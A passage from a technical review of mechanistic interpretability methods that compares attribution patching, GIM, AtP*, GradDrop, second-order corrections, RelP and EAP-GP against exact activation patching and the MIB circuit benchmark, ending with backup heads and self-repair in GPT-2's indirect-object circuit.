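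To find the gradient, let $z$ be the model's final score for an answer, and let $g_k=\partial z/\partial s_k$ be the effect on $z$ of paying slightly more attention to position $k$. The derivative of softmax is $\partial s_k/\partial a_j=s_k(\mathbb{1}[k=j]-s_j)$, where the bracket equals 1 if $k=j$ and 0 otherwise. The chain rule then gives

$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}=s_j g_j-s_j\sum_k s_k g_k=s_j\sum_k s_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

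The last step holds because the weights sum to one. In the example, the gradient of the head's output $z$ with respect to the first score is $0.5\times[0.5(1-1)+0.5(1-1)+0(1-0)]=0$.

Edin and colleagues prove that the gradient is close to zero whenever $g_k$ is nearly the same at every position with a non-negligible weight. With the tolerances written out, suppose that $g$ differs by at most $\delta$ between any two of those positions. Let the remaining positions have a total weight of $r$, and let $g$ there differ from $g_j$ by at most $G$. Then

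$$\left|\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j}\right|\le s_j\,\bigl[(1-r)\,\delta+r\,G\bigr].$$

Both terms are small if the attended positions together hold nearly all the attention weight and their values have the same effect on $z$, even if the values themselves differ.

### Removing a key or a query

How the vanishing gradient changes a ranking of components depends on which attention scores each component affects. A key affects only the score for its own position, whereas the query affects the scores for all three positions.

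With scores of 6, 6 and 0 and the same values as before, the weights are about 0.499, 0.499 and 0.001, and the output is 0.999. Removing a component that supplies the whole key at the first position sets only that position's score to 0. If a component that supplies the whole query is removed instead, all three scores become 0 and the head attends equally to all three positions.

| Component removed | Actual fall in output | Fall estimated from the gradient |
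|---|---|---|
| Supplies the first key | 0.0012 | 0.0037 |
| Supplies the query | 0.33 | 0.0074 |

For the component behind the query, the estimate is about 45 times too small. In the OR example with two components, activation times gradient matched single ablation exactly. Here it misses the large effect of ablating one component, because that component controls both redundant positions.

These results are compatible with Ye's finding that gradients overrate some heads, because the two studies use different gradients and different scores. Edin and colleagues study the gradient with respect to attention scores, through which attribution reaches the components that supply the queries and keys, and they multiply gradients by activation differences. Ye takes the norm of the gradient with respect to a head's value and output weights. That gradient doesn't pass through the head's own softmax.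 In the three-position example, the gradient with respect to each of the first two values is 0.5 even though the gradient with respect to their scores is zero. Attention self-repair in later heads could lower Ye's scores for the earlier components that supply their queries and keys, but this would make gradients underrate those components, not overrate them.

### Changing the backward pass

Edin and colleagues' correction, Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), builds on edge attribution patching. That method scores the connection, or edge, from component $i$ to a later component $j$ as

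$$I_{ij}=(a_i-\tilde a_i)^\top\frac{\partial z}{\partial h_j},$$

where $a_i$ and $\tilde a_i$ are now the outputs of component $i$ on the original and contrasting prompts, and $h_j$ is the input to component $j$. GIM leaves the forward passes and the formula alone and changes how the backward pass computes the gradient, so it costs about as much as the unmodified method.

At each softmax, GIM divides the attention scores by a temperature of 2 and uses the resulting weights to compute the gradient. This spreads the weights more evenly, so positions that had almost no weight contribute more to the gradient. In the example with scores of 6, 6 and 0, the third weight rises from 0.001 to 0.024. With the new weights, the estimate for the query component rises from 0.0074 to 0.14, closer to its actual effect of 0.33. But the estimate for the key component also rises, to 0.07, nearly 60 times its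 actual effect.

Edin and colleagues acknowledge that a joint effect is the right target only if an intervention changes all the interacting attention scores. GIM assumes this always happens, an assumption they call naive. It is hard to know which deep-layer scores would change after an intervention on an early-layer component, because the number of paths between them grows exponentially with depth. GIM is designed to estimate joint effects, which may also be why it recovers the most important single heads slightly less well than attribution patching does on a GPT-2 task that Zhang and Wang tested.

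The temperature of 2 is a compromise. Edin and colleagues chose it based on results for one model on two datasets, and later found that the best value varied between models and datasets. Very high temperatures made the attributions worse.

GIM also freezes layer normalisation by storing each standard deviation $\sigma$ in the forward pass and treating it as a constant in the backward pass. Otherwise, the gradient would include the rescaling that occurs when a contribution shrinks, because $\sigma$ falls and dividing by it enlarges everything else in the stream.

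GIM's remaining change addresses products, which the gradient counts twice when both factors depend on the same input. In an example from Edin and colleagues, the gradient gives 360 for a true change of 180. A query of 12 and a key of 15 would produce these figures if removing the input set both to zero. The product would fall by 180, but the gradient would attribute 180 to the path through the query and another 180 to the path through the key. GIM therefore halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies a query by a key, an attention weight by a value, or one projection by the other inside a gated MLP, which most recent models use.

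Halving is exact only when both factors depend equally on the component. If a component supplies the query of 12 but does not affect the key, removing it still lowers the product by 180. The ordinary gradient correctly gives 180, but halving it gives 90. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for individual components, whose outputs may affect one factor more than the other.

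*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) uses a related method called RelP. It halves the gradient inside gated MLPs and freezes normalisation, but it also holds the attention weights constant, which avoids the vanishing gradient by removing the path on which it occurs. The paper proves that, with these changes, the scores keep the same total from layer to layer. However, no credit passes through queries and keys, so a component that only influences where a later head attends gets none.

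### Self-repair in language models

To look for attention self-repair in real models, Edin and colleagues started with the top 1 percent of attention weights, ranked by $g_j s_j$. For each one, they took the full set of weights the head computed at that position. They counted the set as a case of self-repair if at least two of its weights exceeded 0.01 and $g$ was nearly equal across those positions, with a standard deviation below a tenth of its mean. Every input had such cases, averaging 65 to 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

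These counts are hard to interpret without a denominator. Llama-3.2 1B has 512 attention heads, so it computes about 172,000 sets of attention weights on a prompt of 336 tokens, the average length in one of the datasets. Self-repair is therefore present everywhere, but we can't tell from the counts what share of the important attention it affects.

In the cases they found, the researchers ablated the two largest attention scores separately and together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, and the raised-temperature gradient matched the joint effect better than the ordinary gradient did. They measured the effects by the change in $\sum_k g_k s_k$ instead of rerunning the model, so that later components couldn't compensate. This isolates what happens inside the softmax but doesn't establish how much the model's answer would change. Some superadditivity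 was also to be expected, because the researchers selected cases where $g$ was nearly equal.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

A better gradient should also produce better circuits. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduces the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark for comparing methods of finding circuits. The benchmark covers four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, and four kinds of task: the Mary and John sentences, arithmetic with numbers of up to two digits, simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and school science questions. It doesn't test every model on every task.

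A method first scores all the edges. The benchmark then builds circuits of ten sizes, from 0.1 percent of the edges to all of them, and replaces everything outside each circuit with activations from a contrasting prompt. Let $m$ be the difference between the model's raw scores for the correct answer and for the answer that would be correct on the contrasting prompt. The faithfulness of circuit $C_k$, which contains a proportion $k$ of the edges, is

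$$f(C_k)=\frac{m(C_k)-m(\varnothing)}{m(\text{full model})-m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty circuit. A faithfulness of 0 means that the circuit recovers nothing, and 1 means that it prefers the correct answer as strongly as the full model does. Two metrics summarise the results over all sizes:

$$\text{CPR}=\int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk,\qquad \text{CMD}=\int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk.$$

Better methods have a higher integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) and a lower integrated circuit-model distance (CMD). If every circuit matched the full model, CPR would be 1 and CMD 0. CPR can exceed 1 because a circuit that leaves out harmful edges may favour the correct answer more strongly than the full model does. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding components that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that work against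 the correct answer.

Edin and colleagues report these averages:

| Method | CPR (higher is better) | CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| With integrated gradients over activations | 1.30 | 0.10 |
| With integrated gradients over inputs | 1.56 | 0.07 |
| GIM | 2.13 | 0.07 |

GIM beat all three other methods on CPR in every combination of model and task. Its CPR of 2.13 means its circuits favoured the correct answer, on average, more than twice as strongly as the full models did. GIM did no better on CMD than the best integrated-gradients variant, and only slightly better than plain edge attribution patching.

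The difference may arise from how edges are ranked. Circuits for CPR are built by adding the edges with the highest signed scores first, so harmful edges come last. Circuits for CMD are built using absolute scores, so a method gains no advantage from distinguishing helpful edges from harmful ones. Edin and colleagues suggest that GIM is better at making this distinction. They also object to CMD because a method that correctly gives a harmful edge a large negative score will include it early and lose faithfulness. This objection is fair if the aim is to find what supports a behaviour, but a full explanation also needs the harmful edges.

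Arora, Wu and colleagues report an average CMD of 0.08 for RelP on Llama 3.1, the same as for edge attribution patching. Edin and colleagues' figures for GIM on the same tasks average 0.11. These results also give no sign that passing more credit through queries and keys helps on this metric.

Exact measurements of single edges didn't always beat gradients either. On the Mary and John task, activation patching of each edge gave a CPR of 2.30 in GPT-2, slightly above GIM's 2.24, but only 1.21 in Qwen-2.5, against GIM's 2.02. Mueller and colleagues, who ran the exact method, used fewer examples for it because it was slow. They add that the effect of removing one edge may be a poor guide to the effect of removing many, as we would expect with redundancy.

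### Which of GIM's changes matters

Edin and colleagues also removed each modification from GIM in turn, though they did this for scores of input tokens instead of circuits, to save computation. They removed tokens cumulatively and measured the average change in the output, relative to its original value. Removing the highest-scoring tokens first gives comprehensiveness, which should be high. Removing the lowest-scoring first gives sufficiency, which should be low. Averaging their published results over five models and six datasets gives:

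| Version | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Full GIM | 0.67 | 0.29 |
| Without the raised temperature | 0.66 | 0.32 |
| Without frozen normalisation | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| Without halving at products | 0.36 | 0.60 |

Of GIM's three changes, only the raised temperature targets attention self-repair, and it made the least difference. Adding it alone to the ordinary gradient lowered average comprehensiveness from 0.38 to 0.37, while adding the halving alone raised it to 0.49. The changes work better together than separately, but most of GIM's advantage on these tests comes from the other two. Edin and colleagues expect improvements on tokens to carry over to circuits, since both use the same gradients. If so, GIM's high CPR is weak evidence that vanishing attention gradients are a major source of error in circuits.

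### Later benchmark results

Newer methods have since raised CPR scores. Most of their results come from a private test set, so they aren't directly comparable with GIM's average of 2.13, which comes from the public one. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov et al., 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark. One team averaged scores from several methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2. Another found that some edges scored positive on some samples of the data and negative on others. It achieved some of the best CMD scores by filtering out these edges and making other changes to how it selected edges. This again suggests that getting the sign of an edge's score right matters.

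*Matryoshka attribution* (Arora, Acharya et al., 2026) placed first on the official leaderboard, with an average CPR of 5.6 against 1.95 for the runner-up. The method learns a ranking of components. Each training step picks a random circuit size, blends the activations of lower-ranked components towards their values on a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking so that the model keeps its original answer. Because many components change at once, the ranking can reflect their joint effects, which gradients computed on the intact model do not capture. On the public test set, Matryoshka attribution significantly outperformed every method the researchers re-ran, including GIM.

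The same paper identifies two flaws in CPR. Faithfulness has no upper limit, so very high values at some circuit sizes can make up for failures at others. The integral also gives equal weight to equal ranges of circuit size, so large circuits dominate it. Even a random ordering gets about 0.25 from the range between 50 and 100 percent of the components, because the circuit eventually includes everything.

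Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) report in *Slaying the Hydra* that overshoot accounts for most of Matryoshka attribution's lead on CPR. They compared its released circuits with those from their own method, JuntaLearner, which learns from the effects of patching whole sets of components. Over twelve combinations of model and task, their totals correspond to an average CMD of about 0.24 for JuntaLearner and 0.92 for Matryoshka attribution. Matryoshka attribution scored higher on their alternative summary, which caps faithfulness at 1 and gives small circuits more weight, because its circuits recovered the behaviour at smaller sizes. Overshoot therefore doesn't explain its whole lead, but a CPR several times above 1 is a poor measure of how well a circuit matches the model.

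## Where attribution patching goes wrong in pretrained models

CPR scores describe whole circuits, so they don't show how well attribution patching estimates the effect of patching a single component. Attribution patching estimates this effect well for most attention heads. In four models from GPT-2 small to Gemma-2-2B, Zhang and Wang found a median error of 4 to 7 percent when they compared a head's estimated effect with its measured effect. When they patched the whole residual stream, the median error was 42 to 45 percent.

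Attribution patching's errors are larger for the heads with the largest measured effects. Zhang and Wang averaged the absolute errors of the estimates for the top five heads and divided by the range of the measured effects. The result was between 7 and 69 percent across 14 combinations of model and task.

### Saturated attention

In 2024, Kramár and colleagues studied these failures in Pythia, a family of open language models, at sizes from 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They used attribution patching as a first pass, then patched the highest-scoring components one by one to measure their true effects. An overestimate wastes one forward pass, but a component whose effect is underestimated may never be checked, so they concentrated on these false negatives and found two common kinds.

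One kind of error arises in the softmax. Suppose a head attends to two positions, and the first position's attention score is 8 above the second's, which gives the first position a weight of 0.9997. If a patch lowers the difference by 10, to −2, the weight falls to 0.12, a change of −0.88. But the weight's slope before the patch is only 0.0003, so attribution patching predicts a change of −0.003. This error can occur without redundancy, since the two positions may hold entirely different information.

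The remedy is to recompute the softmax exactly and use the gradient only for what follows it. Let $s(q)$ be the attention weights that result from query $q$, and $q'$ the query from the contrasting prompt. The estimate for patching the query is

$$\hat\Delta_q=\bigl(s(q')-s(q)\bigr)^\top\frac{\partial M}{\partial s}.$$

A key affects the attention weights at its own position and every later one, so its estimate sums over all these positions. Correcting the estimates for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

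In the earlier example with scores of 6, 6 and 0, this method gives the exact effects, a fall of 0.33 for the query and 0.0012 for the key, whereas GIM's raised temperature gave 0.14 and 0.07. Correcting a vanishing softmax gradient therefore doesn't require replacing single effects with joint ones. However, the fix applies only to attributions for the queries and keys themselves. Attributions for the components in earlier layers that supply those queries and keys still depend on the ordinary softmax gradient.

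### Cancellation and GradDrop

The second kind of false negative occurs when a component's direct and indirect effects nearly cancel. The direct effect reaches the output through the residual stream, and the indirect effect passes through later layers that read from the stream. Suppose the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9.5, for a total of 0.5. If the gradient overstates the indirect effect by 5 percent, the estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, which is 20 times too small.

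When a component is patched, later layers can compensate for the change and offset most of the component's direct effect. For example, a component with a direct effect of 10 might have a measured patching effect of only 0.5. The gradient estimate can be smaller still, which hides the component further. A more accurate estimate would be closer to 0.5, but it would still not reveal the direct effect of 10.

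Kramár and colleagues' method for reducing cancellation, GradDrop, blocks one layer at a time in the backward pass. For layer $\ell$, it sets the gradient through that layer's contribution to the residual stream to zero, then computes the attribution-patching estimate $\hat\Delta_c^{(\ell)}$ for every component $c$. After doing this for all $L$ layers, it combines the absolute values:

$$\text{GradDrop}_c=\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_c^{(\ell)}\right|$$

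The sum has only $L-1$ useful terms because a component's estimate is zero when its own layer is blocked. Suppose the model in the example has 12 layers and the compensating layer carries the whole indirect effect. The component's estimate is 0 with its own layer blocked, 10 with the compensating layer blocked, and 0.025 in each of the other ten cases. Its GradDrop score is 10.25/11, or about 0.93. This is a poor estimate of the true effect, 0.5, but it makes the component much more likely to be checked. GradDrop takes $L$ backward passes, or about half as many if the implementation reuses intermediate results.

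Kramár and colleagues compared direct and total effects in Pythia-12B to test whether cancellation explained the false negatives. Among components with any direct effect, the median ratio of direct to total effect was 0.77. For the three neurons that GradDrop helped most, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two ratios are consistent with cancellation between direct and indirect effects. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths. GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, because cancellation tends to depend on the prompt.

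AtP* combines the query-key fix with GradDrop. Even without these changes, attribution patching found the most important components with fewer forward passes than every alternative in the study, including patching random subsets or fixed blocks of components. The false negatives were a small minority. But Kramár and colleagues evaluated only how the estimates ranked components, not how close they were to the true effects.

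They also proposed a way to bound the effects of components that the first pass missed. The method patches many random subsets of components. For each component, it compares the average effect of patching subsets that contain it with the average effect of patching subsets that don't. If the effects of components add, the difference estimates the component's own effect. A statistical test then gives an upper limit, at a chosen confidence level, on the effect of any component outside the top-scoring group.

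This limit does little to correct for redundancy. In the OR example, if each component enters a subset with probability $p$, including the first raises the average damage by only $p$, because the second is also in the subset with probability $p$. With $p=0.01$, each component would seem to have almost no effect, although removing both eliminates the behaviour.

### The second-order correction

Saturation and cancellation both depend on how the gradient changes as the activation moves. Zhang and Wang derive the error formula given earlier by following the metric along the path of the patch. Move a component's activation in a straight line from $c(x)$ to $c(x')$, with $\delta=c(x')-c(x)$, and let $\phi(t)$ be the metric after a fraction $t$ of the move. Taylor's theorem gives

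$$\phi(1)-\phi(0)=\phi'(0)+\tfrac12\phi''(0)+\int_0^1(1-t)\bigl[\phi''(t)-\phi''(0)\bigr]dt.$$

The left side is the true patching effect, and $\phi'(0)$ is the attribution-patching estimate. Since $\phi''(0)=\delta^\top H\delta$, the error is half this quadratic form plus the integral. If the Hessian $H$ changes by at most $\Lambda$ per unit of distance, the integral is no larger than

$$\Lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^3\int_0^1 t(1-t)\,dt=\frac{\Lambda\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6}.$$

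The correction adds $\tfrac12\delta^\top H\delta$ to the estimate. Two backward passes are enough to compute $H\delta$ without forming the full Hessian $H$, which would be enormous. The first pass gives the gradient, and the second differentiates the dot product of the gradient and $\delta$. For large patches, Zhang and Wang split the path into $K$ equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each, which lowers the bound on the remaining error by a factor of $K^2$.

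The saturated softmax shows why the number of steps matters. Take the attention weight itself as the metric, and lower the score difference by 10 from two starting points:

| Change in score difference | True change in weight | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | −0.88 | −0.003 | −0.02 | −0.95 |
| 2 to −8 | −0.88 | −1.05 | −5.05 | −0.92 |

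At 8 the curve is so flat that its curvature is also almost zero, so the one-step correction hardly helps. At 2 the curvature is large but soon changes sign. The one-step correction applies the starting curvature to the whole move, which makes a fairly good estimate much worse. With five steps, the estimate comes within 8 percent of the true change in both cases.

Zhang and Wang observed similar behaviour in real models. On the Mary and John task, they swapped the names to create the contrasting prompt. On a task of completing factual statements, they replaced one token with a random one. These are the top-5 errors, in percent:

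| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, Mary and John | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Mary and John | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M, Mary and John | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, facts | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

The one-step correction overshot in Pythia-410M, as it does in the second row of the softmax example. Using five steps fixed the overshoot but removed only about a fifth of the original error.

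Curvature probably doesn't explain the errors that remain after five steps. Integrated gradients along a separate path for each head should converge to the exact patching effect as the number of steps grows. Yet on Pythia-410M, the error rose from 17.26 percent with 10 steps to 18.47 percent with 35. On facts in Gemma-2-2B, the error with 10 steps was 40.57 percent, almost the same as with the five-step correction. Both methods should approach the true effect, so their similar errors more likely come from a numerical problem or a mismatch between the interventions used in the gradient calculation and the patching experiment. The large errors on facts are therefore weak evidence against attribution patching.

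### Where the curvature arises

Zhang and Wang conclude that the main source of error is the network's response to a patch, not the nonlinearity of the patched component. For MLP neurons, they compared the second derivative of the metric with that of the neuron's activation function. The metric's second derivative was 2 to 66 times as large, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Using the activation function's curvature as a correction produced errors above 750 percent.

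Their other results on neurons suggest the opposite. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2 percent when they patched neurons before the activation function and 4.3 percent when they patched them after it. Replacing a neuron's input or its output with the value from the contrasting prompt has the same effect on the model, and the later layers are the same in both cases, so most of the error from patching before the activation function must come from the function itself. The failed local correction doesn't contradict this, because it left out how strongly the metric depends on the neuron's output.

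For these neurons, patching after the activation function also works better than the second-order correction, which reduced the error only from 35.2 percent to 11.7 percent. Kramár and colleagues patched there for the same reason. The conclusion is sounder for attention heads because Zhang and Wang patched each head's output, which comes after its softmax. Any curvature therefore had to come from later in the network.

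### Rankings and the reliability score

Correcting the sizes of the estimates changed the overall ranking of heads very little. Zhang and Wang used Kendall's $\tau$ to measure agreement between two rankings, which is the share of pairs they put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For attribution patching, $\tau$ ranged from 0.35 (68 percent of pairs in the same order) on the Mary and John task in Pythia-410M to 0.72 (86 percent) on facts in Gemma-2-2B. The one-step correction raised $\tau$ by at most 0.015.

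Kendall's $\tau$ is usually lower than Spearman's $\rho$ for the same data. For normally distributed scores, a $\tau$ of 0.35 would correspond to a $\rho$ of about 0.5, compared with Ye's average $\rho$ of 0.27 for weight-gradient norms on sorting. The models and tasks differ too much to tell from this which score is better, but attribution patching shows no sign of a general inversion.

The correction matters more for the highest-ranked heads. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4 (L4H11) had a measured effect of 0.765 on the Mary and John task and ranked 7th. Attribution patching estimated the effect at 0.174 and ranked the head 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. On a task where the model must complete a range of years with a later year, the five-step correction increased the overlap with GPT-2's true top five heads from 70.1 to 83.2 percent.

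Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to identify such heads without patching them. It divides the size of the correction by the size of the original estimate:

$$\tilde R=\frac{|\delta^\top H\delta|}{2\,|\hat\Delta|}$$

For L4H11, this ratio is (0.404 − 0.174)/0.174, or 1.32. A ratio near 0 suggests that curvature has little effect, while a ratio near 1 suggests that the error may be as large as the estimate.

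In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40 percent of components, including 89 percent of those with errors above 50 percent. Only 36 percent of the flagged components had errors that large, compared with about 16 percent of all components, as calculated from these figures. The score is therefore better at ruling components out than at identifying bad estimates. In the softmax example, the score is 5.0 for the first row and 3.8 for the second, even though attribution patching was off by a factor of more than 250 in one case and by only 19 percent in the other.

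### Interactions that the correction leaves out

The correction for component $i$ uses only $H_{ii}$, the second derivatives with respect to its own activation. This is the right choice for estimating the effect of patching $i$ alone, because $H_{ii}$ already includes any response in later layers. The second-order estimate for patching $i$ and $j$ together also needs the cross term $\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$, where redundancy appears.

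In the OR example, activation times gradient equals the effect of single ablation, so the correction is zero. The reliability score is also zero, or undefined if the estimate is zero. Neither the correction nor the score measures how much damage a joint ablation would do.

Cross terms are large in at least one pretrained model. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) measured them in Qwen3-8B on the Mary and John task in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*. For each head, they took the square root of the sum of its squared cross terms and divided it by the head's own second-order term. The median ratio was 5.8 in a group of 32 heads and 77.2 across all 1,152. Dividing by the square root of the number of other heads gives about 1.0 and 2.3 per pair, so a typical cross term is at least as large as the head's own second-order term, which is the one the correction keeps. These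 figures show that interactions are common, but they don't show that redundancy causes them, since AND structures and heads that feed into one another also produce cross terms.

Zhang and Wang say that measuring all the cross terms among $n$ components would take on the order of $n^2$ Hessian-vector products. About $n$ should be enough if each patch is an added shift, because the product for one component's shift contains its cross terms with all the others. Even that takes a lot of compute for large models.

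They also describe a much faster way to obtain the corrections, which takes a single product for all components and reads off each one's part. But that part includes interactions:

$$\tfrac12\delta_i^\top(H\delta)_i=\tfrac12\delta_i^\top H_{ii}\delta_i+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i^\top H_{ij}\delta_j$$

In the OR example, this gives each component a drop of ½, the same value integrated gradients gives when both activations move together. It is no longer a correction to a single effect. The large reductions in single-head error suggest that the main experiments computed a separate product for each head.

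Separate products are slow, though. Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step version. Patching the head and measuring the exact effect takes one forward pass. Zhang, Zheng and Wang's timings show the same problem for MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B. Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took about 169 seconds per layer, while patching all 14,336 took between 53 and 125 seconds, depending on the task. For single effects, exact measurement can be both faster and more accurate than the correction.

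### The disagreement with GIM

Zhang and Wang also tested GIM. Its top-5 error was significantly higher than that of plain attribution patching on 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. The exception was the years task in GPT-2, where GIM lowered the error from 44.06 to 41.35 percent.

This doesn't contradict GIM's strong circuit results, because GIM is designed to capture joint effects, and Zhang and Wang compared it with patching one head at a time. They also ran their own method on the circuit benchmark, so the two methods can be compared directly for two models on the Mary and John task. The CPR figures for GIM come from Edin and colleagues, who used the same public test set.

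| Model | Measure | Attribution patching | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Top-5 error (%) | 18.07 | 2.97 | 54.71 |
| GPT-2 | CPR | 1.19 | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Top-5 error (%) | 16.53 | 6.58 | 25.65 |
| Gemma-2-2B | CPR | 1.28 | 2.15 | 3.54 |

GIM had by far the worst single-head estimates in both models, yet it tied for the best CPR in GPT-2 and had the best in Gemma-2-2B. Across the six combinations that both papers tested, its average CPR was 2.53, compared with 1.90 for the five-step correction and 1.08 for plain attribution patching. A method can therefore get a high CPR without estimating single-head effects accurately. GIM's lead doesn't prove that it measures joint effects accurately, because a circuit can raise its CPR by overshooting the full model.

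GIM's poor single-head results may be partly a matter of scale, since GIM halves some gradients. Scale can't be the whole explanation, because GIM also ranked the heads less accurately. In GPT-2, its overlap with the true top five heads was 74.8 percent, compared with 87.6 percent for attribution patching.

In another comparison in the same paper, however, GIM did better than attribution patching. Over 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, the error for attention heads was 4.4 percent with attribution patching, 2.6 percent with GIM, 2.9 percent with AtP*, and 1.0 percent with the second-order correction. This test also included heads outside the five most important, so GIM may improve the estimates for typical heads while distorting those for the most important ones.

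### RelP and EAP-GP

Another approach replaces the gradient with a quantity less sensitive to flat regions. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) keeps the formula for attribution patching but uses coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for tracing a network's output back to its inputs. At an activation function, RelP passes back the ratio of output to input instead of the slope. Arora, Wu and colleagues applied RelP to Llama 3.1.

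Using ratios can make a large difference. GELU, a common activation function, turns an input of −0.75 into −0.17, but its slope there is almost zero, so a gradient-based estimate of the effect of changing the input is also almost zero. The ratio of output to input is 0.23, and multiplying it by 0.75 gives the exact change in output when the input is set to zero. The result isn't exact when the patch moves the input to another value, so RelP remains an approximation to activation patching.

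Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with activation patching on 100 pairs of prompts from the Mary and John task, using eight models. RelP agreed with activation patching better overall, especially for MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with activation patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP, which uses the same amount of compute. Pearson's correlation, which they used, depends heavily on the largest values and ignores overall scale, so RelP's estimated effects could still be the wrong size. The result does show that attribution patching can fail almost completely on whole MLP outputs, even though it works well for most heads.

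*EAP-GP* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) changes the path used for integrated gradients to deal with flat regions, where the gradient is close to zero. For one connection in GPT-2, the first and last fifths of the straight path between the two activations were flat. EAP-GP instead chooses each step to move the model's output as quickly as possible toward its value at the contrasting activation. It then averages the gradients along this new path and multiplies the average by the difference between the two original activations.

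On six datasets in GPT-2 models, circuits from EAP-GP reproduced the full model's behaviour up to 17.7 percent better than those from earlier gradient methods. But a correct average can include flat regions. In the earlier example of a function that rises and then stays flat, averaging the slope over the whole path gave the correct effect of 1, while averaging over only the rising half would give 2. Avoiding flat regions may help to rank connections, but the scores are no longer guaranteed to match the effects of patching them.

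### Correcting estimates with a few measurements

Exact patching is practical for a small number of components, so Zhang, Zheng and Wang used it to correct the estimates for the rest. Their method, Guided-AP, relies on errors on the same prompt often having the same sign. It allows 256 exact measurements per layer. The first 64 go to neurons drawn evenly from eight groups, ordered from lowest to highest estimated effect. Guided-AP adds the median error in this sample to the estimates of all unmeasured neurons, and uses the other 192 measurements on the neurons with the largest estimates.

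In Gemma-2-9B, this lowered the average error by 17 to 26 percent on three tasks, compared with spending the same time only checking the largest estimates. The sample has to be representative. Calculating the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates instead raised the error in eight of nine combinations of model and task.

The improvement is useful mainly for estimating the sizes of effects. Plain attribution patching already had a total error of less than 2 percent of the total effect, and both Guided-AP and simple checking found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. At an error target of 1 percent, Guided-AP was 7.9 times faster than simple checking on the Mary and John task, but it was slower on subject-verb agreement and missed the target on the facts task.

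Errors can also recur from prompt to prompt, so averaging over a dataset doesn't remove them. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the effects of some heads by patching them on 50 prompts, then used the average errors in the estimates to correct the average estimates on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this reduced the error by 75 to 79 percent in two Qwen models without further patching. On the Mary and John task in Qwen2.5-7B, it increased the error by 52 percent. The researchers had measured each head mainly on prompts where its estimated effect was large, and the errors there may not have been typical of the other prompts.

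## Backup heads and compensation in later layers

Backup heads matter only once another head has been removed, so more accurate estimates of the effect of removing each head on its own don't help to find them. The best-documented examples are in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification task, in which the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".

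### The indirect-object circuit

The task is called indirect-object identification because the model has to predict the name of the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues published a circuit for it in 2023. Heads in earlier layers detect that "John" appears twice and pass this information to the last position. Three name-mover heads in layers 9 and 10 (of 12, counting from 0) then attend to "Mary" and write that name to the residual stream. Eight backup name movers in layers 9 to 11 can do the same but normally contribute little.

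The small drop in the margin described earlier, from 2.57 to 2.29 after zero ablation of all three name movers, hides much larger changes inside the model. Gong and colleagues measured the heads' direct contributions, meaning the part of the margin that comes straight from a head's own output and not through later layers:

| Heads | Intact model | Name movers removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 | −2.52 |
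| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 | +1.11 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.77 | 0.39 | +1.17 |

The backups roughly triple their contribution, but they replace less than half of what the name movers supplied. The other 133 heads replace slightly more than the backups do, because their combined contribution changes from negative to positive. These heads include two negative name movers, which normally lower the score of the correct name. So part of the compensation may come from heads that lower the score of "Mary" less, rather than from heads that raise it more.

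Ablating the eight backups alone lowers the margin by 0.30, ablating the other three heads alone lowers it by 0.28, and ablating all eleven lowers it by 1.30. The interaction between the two groups is therefore 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. About half the margin remains after all eleven heads are ablated, so other components must also support the answer.

### Early studies of self-repair

Wang and colleagues suspected that backup heads came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) showed that dropout isn't necessary, because they found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without it. Using 1,209 factual prompts, they replaced one layer's output at a time with its output on other prompts. After some replacements, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer.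 They called this the Hydra effect. Late MLPs often lowered the top answer's score, but they lowered it less after some replacements.

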